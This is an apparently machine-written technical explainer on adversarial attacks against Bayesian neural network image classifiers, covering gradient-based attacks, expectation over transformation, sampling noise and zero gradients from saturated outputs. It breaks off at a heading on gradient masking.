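# Adversarial attacks on Bayesian neural networks: cheap gradient attacks, gradient-free attacks, and what they show about robustness

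## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what counts as an adversarial example for one?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how the network calculates its output. An ordinary image classifier uses them to turn pixel values into a probability for each possible class. Training an ordinary network means searching for one setting of the weights that fits a set of labelled pictures, whereas training a BNN produces a distribution over settings. To classify a picture with a BNN, the user draws several settings from that distribution, runs the picture through the network with each one and averages the class probabilities.

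People use the distribution over weights mainly to estimate uncertainty. Many weight settings can fit a limited training set, and their predictions may be similar on familiar images but differ on unusual ones. A single trained network has only one of these settings, so it can't show where the predictions differ.

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly, often too slightly to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Accurate ordinary networks are so often vulnerable to such inputs that some researchers suspect the weakness is intrinsic to certain models or datasets, according to *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). Researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about whether Bayesian neural networks share this weakness.

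### From prior to average prediction

Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ describes which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the data; usually it is just a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the training labels under the network with weights $w$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

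$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Weight settings that fit the training labels badly get almost no probability. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the integral of $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ over all possible weights, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size. Practical methods therefore work from the numerator, which is easy to evaluate for any one setting.

For a new input $x$ the ideal prediction is an average over the whole posterior, and in practice a Monte Carlo average over $S$ sampled networks replaces it:

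$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s),\qquad w_s\sim p(w\mid D)$$

Suppose three sampled networks classify a picture of a 7 and give the class "7" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with the remaining probability on "1". The average probability for "7" is 0.7, so the BNN classifies the picture as a 7, although the third network alone would classify it as a 1.

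### Four ways of getting the samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a weight setting as the position of a particle on a landscape where low ground means high posterior probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and proposes its final position as the next sample. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run the samples follow the exact posterior, but getting there takes a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, one sample took 70,248 steps, each needing a gradient over the whole training set. The full run yielded 720 usable samples and took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary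 passes through the data. They presented HMC as a tool for measuring the posterior and said explicitly that it was not a practical method. Even with this much computation, the distributions of some individual weights clearly still differed between separate runs, though those of most predictions agreed.

Variational inference (VI) turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior by maximising

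$$\mathcal{F}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second penalises distance from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far apart two distributions are. $\mathcal{F}$ is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it never exceeds $\log p(D)$. The gap between them equals the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so increasing $\mathcal{F}$ brings $q$ closer to the posterior. In the mean-field version, $q$ is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Sampling a weight only requires drawing standard Gaussian noise $z$ and setting $w=m+\sigma z$. However, the fitted distribution has a single peak and no correlations between weights, whereas Izmailov and colleagues found their HMC samples scattered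 over a region of complicated shape that no single Gaussian would cover.

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at every step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, and each random pattern of missing units counts as one sampled network. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) class this as a simple form of variational inference. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) are stricter in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. They say that dropout has a variational interpretation, but that its training does not directly optimise the variational objective.

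Shen and colleagues put SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) in the same category. SWAG continues ordinary training after the network has reached a good solution, records the weights along the way, fits a Gaussian to them and samples new weights from it. If the Gaussian shrinks to a point, every sample is the same ordinary network.

The ranking by compute is fairly clear. HMC needs by far the most, and mean-field VI comes next, although Shen and colleagues have reduced the compute needed to train it to nearly that of Adam, a standard optimiser for ordinary networks. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG need little more compute than training one network.

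HMC also comes closest to the exact posterior, but the order below it is less clear. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles, which are several ordinary networks trained from different starting points, made predictions closer to HMC's than standard mean-field VI did, even though many people do not count ensembles as Bayesian. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) treat SWAG as the crudest of the approximations they study in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, which seems reasonable because SWAG is so close to ordinary training. Monte Carlo dropout is probably one of the cruder approximations too.

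### How large a BNN can be

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the running time of variational inference (VI) grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) slows down disproportionately because every sample needs many gradient evaluations.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling is ready for wider use. They cite image networks with 11 million, 22 million and 73 million sampled weights, and one language model, Llama 3, with 218 million of its 8 billion weights sampled. These examples use methods related to HMC that need less computation, and Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at such sizes. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), by contrast, describes iterative sampling as prohibitive for large models. The disagreement is partly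 about what counts as large, since tens of millions of weights is large for a BNN but tiny for a language model.

VI has been applied to larger networks. Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch, and *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits a mean-field Gaussian over the 305 million weights of an image network, starting from pretrained weights. By August 2026, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) were sampling weights for 7-billion-parameter language models in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, though they used the samples to vary the models' attempts at mathematics and coding problems during training rather than to average predictions. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a 32-billion-parameter model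 as the largest Bayesian language model to date, but its method adds only 2,064 parameters to represent the uncertainty.

Prediction also takes more computation, because every sampled network has to process every input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that modern sampled BNNs need up to 1,000 times as much computation for prediction as a single network. An attacker who needs many predictions or gradients faces the same increase.

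Research on attacks has almost entirely used smaller networks. Yuan and colleagues attacked networks with one or two hidden layers and left out CIFAR-10 because they could not train HMC or mean-field networks to good accuracy on it. The largest BNN that Feng and colleagues trained themselves was a ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, and they used HMC only on a four-layer network. They also attacked a ResNet-50, which is roughly twice as large, when they re-examined an earlier study of Monte Carlo dropout.

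### Adversarial examples and the two standard attacks

Let $\bar p_i(x)$ be the BNN's average probability for class $i$. In the definition that Yuan and colleagues use, an altered input $\tilde x$ is an adversarial example for the BNN if

$$\arg\max_i \bar p_i(\tilde x)\neq\arg\max_i \bar p_i(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The right-hand condition limits the change in each pixel to at most the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. The left-hand condition requires a change in which class has the highest average probability, so fooling some of the sampled networks may not be enough. In the example of the 7, lowering the second network's probability from 0.8 to 0.3 changes that network's answer, but the average is still 0.53, so the BNN's answer is still 7. Lowering it to 0.1 brings the average to 0.47, and the attack succeeds. Feng and colleagues measure success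 against the true label instead of the BNN's original answer, which is equivalent for pictures that the BNN originally classified correctly.

The standard attacks come from work on ordinary networks. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

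The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, with the weights held still. It indicates for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This would be the best possible move if the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, which it is not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient at each:

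$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, the operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. An attacker can start from the original picture or from a random point near it. With a BNN, the attacker must also choose whether to differentiate the average of the sampled networks' losses or the loss of their average prediction, because the two gradients differ.

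Both attacks assume white-box access. For a BNN, Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker knows the whole model and its parameters and can draw samples from its posterior. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

Three datasets recur throughout the literature:

- MNIST consists of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same size and format, with ten kinds of clothing and accessories in place of the digits.
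- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

MNIST is the easiest of these datasets, and Feng and colleagues warn that many defences that worked on it failed elsewhere. The usual values of $\varepsilon$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues used a much weaker attacker, with 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Feng and colleagues.

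### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack, so it depends on the attack used. Feng and colleagues attacked an ordinary four-layer network that classified 99.3% of clean MNIST images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 37.2% after FGSM and 1.1% after 40 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness, because PGD found adversarial examples for almost all the images that the network still classified correctly after FGSM.

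Finding the worst input within $\varepsilon$ is a hard optimisation problem with many local peaks, and an attack may not solve it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can fail just because it searched poorly. Robust accuracy measured under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The search can also fail even when an adversarial example is close to the original picture. If the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and FGSM returns the picture unchanged. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless to an attacker. This is why, according to Feng and colleagues, researchers conventionally call a model robust only if it withstands alterations within the permitted size from any method. No finite list of failed attacks can establish that, though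 a longer and more varied list is better evidence than a short one.

### Why people expected BNNs to resist

One reason to expect robustness was that a Bayesian neural network averages predictions over networks sampled from its posterior. An attack on a single network exploits peculiarities of its weights. Other samples should have different peculiarities, so an alteration that fools one network should leave the others, and the average prediction, largely unaffected. Bortolussi and colleagues later proved a version of this for an idealised limit, in which the expected gradient vanishes even when every sampled network is vulnerable on its own. The argument depends on the samples differing substantially. A narrow Gaussian around one trained solution may produce networks that the same alteration fools in the same way, and averaging them then helps very little.

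The other reason was that a BNN's uncertainty could help users spot adversarial examples. On a common view, adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data source can produce. The training data place few constraints on the networks' predictions there, so the sampled networks should disagree, and a user could distrust any prediction on which they do. Bortolussi and colleagues cite an early experiment in which adversarial examples for HMC-trained BNNs tended to have high uncertainty, but it used a simplified synthetic dataset.

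Some evidence from real photographs supports the general idea. Izmailov and colleagues trained a BNN with HMC on CIFAR-10 and used its confidence to detect images from outside that dataset. On photographs of house numbers it scored 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A deep ensemble scored 0.85, and a specialised detection method scored 0.99. The same BNN did badly when they added blur, noise and other corruptions, none of them designed to cause errors, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Deep ensembles were consistently more accurate on these images, and at high levels of corruption even a single ordinary network did better than the BNN.

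## How do random weights complicate a gradient-based attack?

For an ordinary network, one backward pass (the calculation from the loss back through the layers to the picture) gives the exact gradient for a step of FGSM or PGD. With a BNN, the attacker has to choose which average to differentiate, then estimate its gradient from a limited number of sampled networks. Even if the attacker chooses well, the gradient can round to zero when the sampled networks are very confident.

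### The average loss and the loss of the average

Let $f(x,w)$ be the class probabilities from a network with weights $w$, and let $L$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y$. An attacker can take the gradient of each sampled network's loss and average those gradients, which gives the expected gradient. Alternatively, the attacker can average the predictions first and differentiate the loss of the result:

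$$g_{\text{exp}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_x L(f(x,w),y)\big]\qquad\qquad g_{\text{avg}}(x)=\nabla_x L\big(\mathbb{E}_w[f(x,w)],y\big)$$

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that the two agree if $L$ is linear, for example if it is just the difference between the outputs for two fixed classes. Cross-entropy contains a logarithm, so they generally differ. Write $p_s(x)$ for the probability that sampled network $s$ gives the true class. Differentiating the loss of the average over $S$ samples gives

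$$g_{\text{avg}}(x)\approx\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p_s(x)}{\sum_{r}p_r(x)}\,\nabla_x\big(-\log p_s(x)\big)$$

The expected gradient adds up the same terms, but each has weight $1/S$. The loss of the average therefore gives more weight to networks that still favour the true class. The average loss weights all networks equally, including those the attacker has already fooled. Since $-\log p$ has no upper limit, the average loss can keep rising as a fooled network gives the true class less and less probability, even though this barely changes the average prediction.

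In an example with invented numbers, two equally likely networks classify a picture with a single pixel $x$ into one of two classes. Each network computes a raw score, the logit $z$, which we assume is linear in $x$. The probability of one of the classes is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Change in logit per unit of $x$ | −2 | +0.3 | |
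| Gradient of the network's own loss | +0.20 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Probability after a step of +1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probability after a step of −1 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The expected gradient is −0.02, so an attacker who wants to raise the average loss steps to the left. For the loss of the average probability, the two gradients are weighted by 0.9/1.1 and 0.2/1.1. The gradient is then 0.82 × 0.20 − 0.18 × 0.24 = +0.12, so the attacker steps to the right. A step of +1 cuts the average probability from 0.55 to 0.40, and the BNN gets the picture wrong. A step of −1 raises the average probability to 0.57.

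The step to the left raised the average loss from 0.86 to 0.94, as the attacker intended. A step to the right would have raised it further, to 0.99, but the attacker can't tell this from the gradient at the starting point. From a random start at about $x=+0.1$ or beyond, the expected gradient would have pointed to the right, so an attack on the average loss can succeed by luck.

For cross-entropy, the average of the networks' losses is never smaller than the loss of their average prediction, and it can be much larger. If three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and one in a million to the true class, the average loss is about 4.7, but the average probability is 0.6, so the BNN still classifies the input correctly. A high average loss therefore doesn't prove that the BNN is close to a mistake.

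Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, faced the same choice between the average loss and the loss of the average, for a classifier that adds random noise to the picture and averages the results. The noise is in the pixels instead of the weights, but the algebra is identical. Their formulas label the average-loss solution "wrong". They explain that maximising the average loss looks for a picture that fools the underlying network despite the noise, whereas the loss of the average measures how well the averaged classifier itself does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had earlier tried the average loss on such classifiers and found it ineffective.

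Feng and colleagues give the same advice for BNNs and call the average loss the weaker target for convex losses such as cross-entropy. The advice is good, but the average loss is not necessarily worse on every picture. When all the sampled networks give the true class similar probabilities, the weights in the formula above are nearly equal, so the two gradients are nearly the same. The gradients differ when the networks disagree, which is what people want from a BNN. Some published evaluations of BNNs used the average loss.

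### Expectation over Transformation

Attacks that average over randomness are usually called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to fool classifiers with physical objects. They printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that an ordinary image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. To find the pattern, they maximised the expected log probability of "rifle" over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, which is equivalent to minimising an average loss. Averaging the loss was reasonable for the turtle because the classifier classifies each photograph separately and its predictions are not averaged.

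Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to classifiers that are themselves random. There they took the expectation of the classifier's output:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

where $t$ is a random transformation of the input. A BNN has random weights in place of $t$, but the identity holds in the same way. It means that an attacker may average gradients after all, provided that they are gradients of the probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the average afterwards only multiplies the result by a number, which leaves every sign unchanged. In the two-network example, the true-class probabilities change by −0.18 and +0.048 per unit of $x$. Their mean is −0.066, and dividing by −0.55 gives +0.12 again.

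Later papers have used the name EOT for both objectives. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes EOT as the mean of several sampled gradients, and *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) writes it as the mean of the gradients of the losses. Feng and colleagues cite EOT for the loss of the expected prediction. *Stochastic Security* (2020) uses a third version, which averages the logits, though it notes that probabilities could be averaged instead. When a paper reports that a model survived an EOT attack, it's worth checking which formula the attack used.

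### Noise from sampling

With either objective, the attacker only has an estimate. Consider one pixel, and suppose that the gradient for that pixel has mean $m$ over the posterior and standard deviation $s$. (For the loss of the average, the gradient to use here is that of the true-class probability.) The average over $S$ samples is roughly normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt{S}$. Its sign is then right with probability

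$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}\,|m|}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table works this out for a noisy pixel with $|m|/s=0.1$. The last column assumes that every pixel is equally noisy, and gives the average effect of one FGSM step as a share of what the exact gradient would achieve if the objective were linear in the pixels.

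| Samples | Chance of the right sign | Share of the possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

With one sample, FGSM changes 46% of the pixels in the wrong direction, which cancels most of the benefit from the other 54%. PGD partly makes up for this if it draws new networks at every step, because the errors then tend to cancel over time. Under the same approximation, and if the gradient stayed constant, 40 steps with one sample each would move a pixel in the right direction overall about 69% of the time, but its average progress would be only about three step lengths out of a possible 40.

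Drawing a single sample also makes the two objectives identical, since the average of one prediction is that prediction. An attack that draws one network per step therefore doesn't target the average prediction any more than the average loss, whatever its code computes. In the two-network example, it would step left and right equally often. With more samples, the estimate of $g_{\text{avg}}$ is still slightly biased, as Salman and colleagues note, because the expected logarithm of a noisy average differs from the logarithm of the true average. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, and this estimate still gave them their strongest attacks. An unbiased alternative that used only the model's outputs produced quite weak attacks, which they attributed to its higher variance.

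Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that sampling can matter a lot when they attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in the network, much as Monte Carlo dropout does. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 random gradients at every step of a longer attack and fixed a numerical fault, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at $\varepsilon=0.015$ and to 0% at $\varepsilon=0.031$. At $\varepsilon=0.031$, accuracy stayed below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the altered picture in all 10 random runs.

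An attack can also fail if it reuses the same random samples at every step. Another defence randomly resized and padded each photograph. Its inventors had attacked it by optimising against a small fixed set of resizings, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded that this attack had overfitted, producing pictures that fooled the classifier under those resizings but not under new ones. When they drew from the whole range of resizings instead, accuracy fell to zero. An attacker who draws ten networks from a BNN's posterior and reuses them at every step runs the same risk, since the defender will draw different ones.

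Reports differ on how many samples are enough. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* found no significant gain beyond 10, and *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found averaging no stronger than ordinary PGD on its own randomised network. Feng and colleagues used 10 samples per step on their BNNs and saw no need for more. Salman and colleagues went up to 128 before the improvement levelled off. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a randomised defence with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 6 percentage points at $\varepsilon=1/255$ and by about 19 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, 6.3 of those points came from going from 10 to 20, so 20 samples were probably still too few.

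These results are compatible because the number of samples needed depends on $|m|/s$. By the formula above, a model with ten times the gradient noise needs a hundred times as many samples for the same accuracy. A number that is enough for one BNN can therefore be far too small for another. The safest check is to increase the number of samples until robust accuracy stops falling.

### Attacking one sample of networks and facing another

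Däubener and Fischer studied in more detail how sampling affects attacks on classifiers that average over random draws, including BNNs, Monte Carlo dropout and networks with noisy inputs. The attacker draws a set of networks $\mathcal{A}$ and computes an alteration $\delta$ against their average. The user then classifies $x+\delta$ with a new set $\mathcal{I}$. The boundary between two classes lies in a slightly different place for each set, so $\delta$ may not point in the most direct direction across the boundary for $\mathcal{I}$.

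Let $M_c(x)=f_y^{\mathcal{I}}(x)-f_c^{\mathcal{I}}(x)$ be the margin by which the user's networks, on average, prefer the true class $y$ to another class $c$. If the outputs are linear in the pixels, the effect of the attack on this margin is

$$M_c(x+\delta)=M_c(x)-\|\nabla M_c(x)\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\alpha_c$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the direction in which the margin falls fastest. All lengths here are Euclidean. The prediction survives exactly when the margin stays positive for every $c$. For curved outputs, Däubener and Fischer derive a sufficient condition: the prediction is certain to survive if, for every other class $c$,

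$$\|\delta\|<\frac{M_c(x)}{\|\nabla M_c(x)\|\cos\alpha_c+\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|}$$

or if the denominator is zero or negative. In this formula $L$ is a constant that limits how quickly the gradient of the margin can change from one picture to a nearby one, and the term with $L$ allows for the worst possible curvature. The condition isn't necessary, since a prediction can fail it and survive anyway. (Däubener and Fischer define their constant for each class's output separately. The difference between two outputs can bend twice as fast as either, so their constant should be doubled before it goes into the formula.)

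A wide margin and a short gradient make both ordinary and Bayesian networks harder to attack. The angle matters because of the sampling. Suppose the margin is 0.6, the gradient has length 0.5 and the outputs are linear. An alteration that points straight at the boundary has to be longer than 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 to succeed. At an angle of 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so the alteration has to be longer than 2.4, and beyond 90 degrees no length is enough.

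Däubener and Fischer conjecture that the angle tends to be large when gradients vary a lot between networks and the mean gradient is small. They support this with a simulation in which they drew pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors with various means and variances. An attacker can reduce the noise in $\delta$, and so the angle, by using more samples, but cannot reduce the noise in the user's draw.

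They infer that extra samples can never fully remove the advantage that randomness gives the defender. Their own formulas suggest that this advantage is limited. For a fixed $\delta$, the average of $\|\nabla M_c\|\cos\alpha_c$ over the user's draws depends only on the mean gradient. If the attacker has found the direction of the mean gradient exactly, that average equals the length of the mean gradient, just as it would for a user with infinitely many samples. Noise in the user's draw creates an angle between $\delta$ and the user's gradient, but it also lengthens that gradient, and on average the two effects cancel. In the linear case, then, random draws at prediction time make the result of an attack less predictable without making the attack weaker on average.

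Däubener and Fischer use the same argument to explain why robustness shouldn't depend on how many samples the user draws, and their measurements mostly support this. Going from 1 to 100 prediction samples raised their BNN's robust accuracy only from 35.8% to 36.5%. *Stochastic Security* reports that the number still matters for individual pictures. In its experiments, some altered pictures seemed to fool the classifier with about 10 samples but were consistently classified correctly with about 150, so a researcher who draws too few samples may count failed attacks as successes.

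In their main experiments, Däubener and Fischer trained a BNN with two hidden layers of 128 units on Fashion-MNIST by variational inference. They compared it with an "infinite mixture", a network with the same layers and the same kind of weight distribution but trained by maximum likelihood. The mixture's weights ended up more varied. On CIFAR-10 they trained two large image networks with Monte Carlo dropout, at dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The attack was a version of FGSM that takes a single step along the gradient rather than its sign. The step had length 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Changing every pixel by the usual $\varepsilon$ gives lengths of 2.8 and 1.7, so the attack was mild, especially on CIFAR-10. The results below use 100 samples for the attack and 100 for the prediction.

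| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Length of mean gradient | Spread of gradient per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, Fashion-MNIST | 85.2% | 36.5% | 0.522 | 0.032 |
| Infinite mixture, Fashion-MNIST | 85.7% | 48.0% | 0.504 | 0.096 |
| Dropout 0.3, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 42.8% | 0.071 | 0.000 |
| Dropout 0.6, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 47.0% | 0.060 | 0.000 |

In each pair, the network with more varied predictions withstood the attack better. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradients fit the explanation. Multiplying the spread per pixel by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a rough length for the noise in a single network's gradient: about 0.9 for the BNN and 2.7 for the mixture. Both are longer than the mean gradient the attacker wants to find. Averaging 100 samples divides the noise by ten, which is plenty for the BNN but leaves a noticeable error in the direction of the mixture's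 gradient. The spread for the dropout networks rounds to zero in both cases, so those figures neither support nor contradict the explanation.

More attack samples lowered robust accuracy on every network, though the effect sometimes leveled off early. For the BNN, 100 and 1,000 samples gave nearly the same result. PGD with 100 steps and newly sampled networks at each step was stronger than the single-step attack, and it also became stronger with more samples.

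Däubener and Fischer also tested a large network on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The network had already been trained to resist attacks, and they added a Gaussian distribution over the weights of its last layer. Robust accuracy fell from 48.0% with one attack sample to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten, while the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.27. Randomness in the last layer alone therefore made a one-sample attack about four points weaker than a ten-sample attack.

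They also checked the robustness conditions on 100 images, using networks smoothed by adding noise to the input to limit $L$. The linear version predicted the BNN's actual robust accuracy well for small changes to the image. The version for curved outputs guaranteed almost nothing for larger changes, because the only available upper bound on $L$ was 20, which is far too cautious. The condition helps explain why attacks fail but is much less useful as a guarantee. It also applies to only one $\delta$, so it doesn't cover a different attack on the same image.

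### Very confident networks and zero gradients

Extra samples don't help if the gradients are all zero. A classifier turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to each logit is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the true class a probability of exactly 1 and every other class exactly 0, all of these gradients are zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

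Exact ones and zeros come from rounding. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, the true class's probability rounds to 1 once its logit leads by about 17. Tiny gradients from the other classes can remain until the lead reaches about 100, after which the gradient is zero. Applying the softmax function twice by mistake can make this worse, because it squeezes the outputs together and distorts the gradient. Feng and colleagues found this error in every earlier BNN study whose code they examined.

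The gradient can become very small long before it reaches zero. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient with cross-entropy was about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, near the original picture and about one half near the closest adversarial example. Cross-entropy did worst of the seven objectives they compared, and the best objective beat it by a factor of three in the quality of the adversarial examples.

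FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so for an ordinary network the gradient's size doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero. In a BNN the size does matter, because the attacker adds up gradients from several networks before taking the sign. In the average loss, a network that is confidently right contributes almost nothing and one that is confidently wrong contributes at full strength, so the networks that the attacker has already fooled determine the direction. In the loss of the average, with two classes, each network contributes in proportion to $p_s(1-p_s)$, which is largest for uncertain networks and close to zero for confident ones, whether right or wrong. This helps the attacker as long as some networks are uncertain, but if all of them are very confident, even this better objective is nearly flat.

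### The Carlini-Wagner loss

The standard remedy is to leave out the softmax function and work on the logits, which change roughly in proportion to the input where cross-entropy can change exponentially, as *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) explains. Write $Z_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$. If the attacker wants the classifier to choose a particular wrong class $t$, the Carlini-Wagner loss is

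$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x)-Z_t(x),\;0\Big)$$

and the attacker tries to make it as small as possible. Suppose that the true class has a logit of 12 and class $t$ has 5, with all the others lower. The loss is 7, and its gradient shows how to bring $t$ closer to the top. Once $t$ is the predicted class, the loss is zero and the search can stop, or, in Carlini and Wagner's original version, go on to shrink the alteration.

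The cut-off at zero causes trouble if an attacker keeps the formula, puts the true class in the place of $t$ and tries to maximise the result. The reasoning behind this seems sound, since a larger value would mean that some wrong class leads the true one. But for a picture that the classifier gets right, the true class already has the highest logit. In the example the formula gives $\max(5-12,0)=0$, and it gives zero for all nearby pictures too. The gradient is exactly zero at every correctly classified picture, which is where an attack has to start. A form that works for the true class is

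$$\max\Big(Z_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i(x),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

which the attacker again tries to make small. It starts at 7 in the example and becomes flat only when a wrong class leads by the chosen amount $\kappa$. With an objective of this form and no fixed limit on the size of the alteration, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* reports success on every picture for two small CIFAR-10 networks.

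The Carlini-Wagner loss is also harder to apply to a BNN, because it needs logits and a BNN averages probabilities. Averaging the sampled networks' logits gives the attacker a different classifier from the one under attack. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class's logit minus the other's is 30, −2 and −2 in three sampled networks. The average difference is +8.7, which strongly favors the true class. But the networks give the true class probabilities of about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so the BNN is already wrong. One extremely confident network can dominate the average logits, but it has limited influence on the average probability because no probability can exceed 1.

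Däubener and Fischer warn of this distortion but still tried the attack, with 100 samples on Fashion-MNIST. The Carlini-Wagner loss on averaged logits was stronger than cross-entropy against the infinite mixture but not against the BNN. The flat region is unlikely to explain the failure on the BNN, because a margin loss without the cut-off performed about as well as the Carlini-Wagner loss. It remains possible in principle, since they describe the reference class $t$ only as arbitrary. Because the Carlini-Wagner loss was stronger against the mixture, the mixture's 48.0% in the table above partly reflects saturated outputs, and its lead over the BNN is probably smaller than it looks there.

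An attacker can also avoid saturation while still attacking the average prediction. The attacker can increase the logarithm of a wrong class's average probability, $\log\bar p_c$, computed directly from the logits, instead of decreasing the true class's average probability. With two classes, the resulting gradient has the same direction as $g_{\text{avg}}$ but a different size. It equals the gradient of $\bar p_c$ divided by $\bar p_c$, so a probability of one in a billion doesn't make it vanish.

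### Gradient masking

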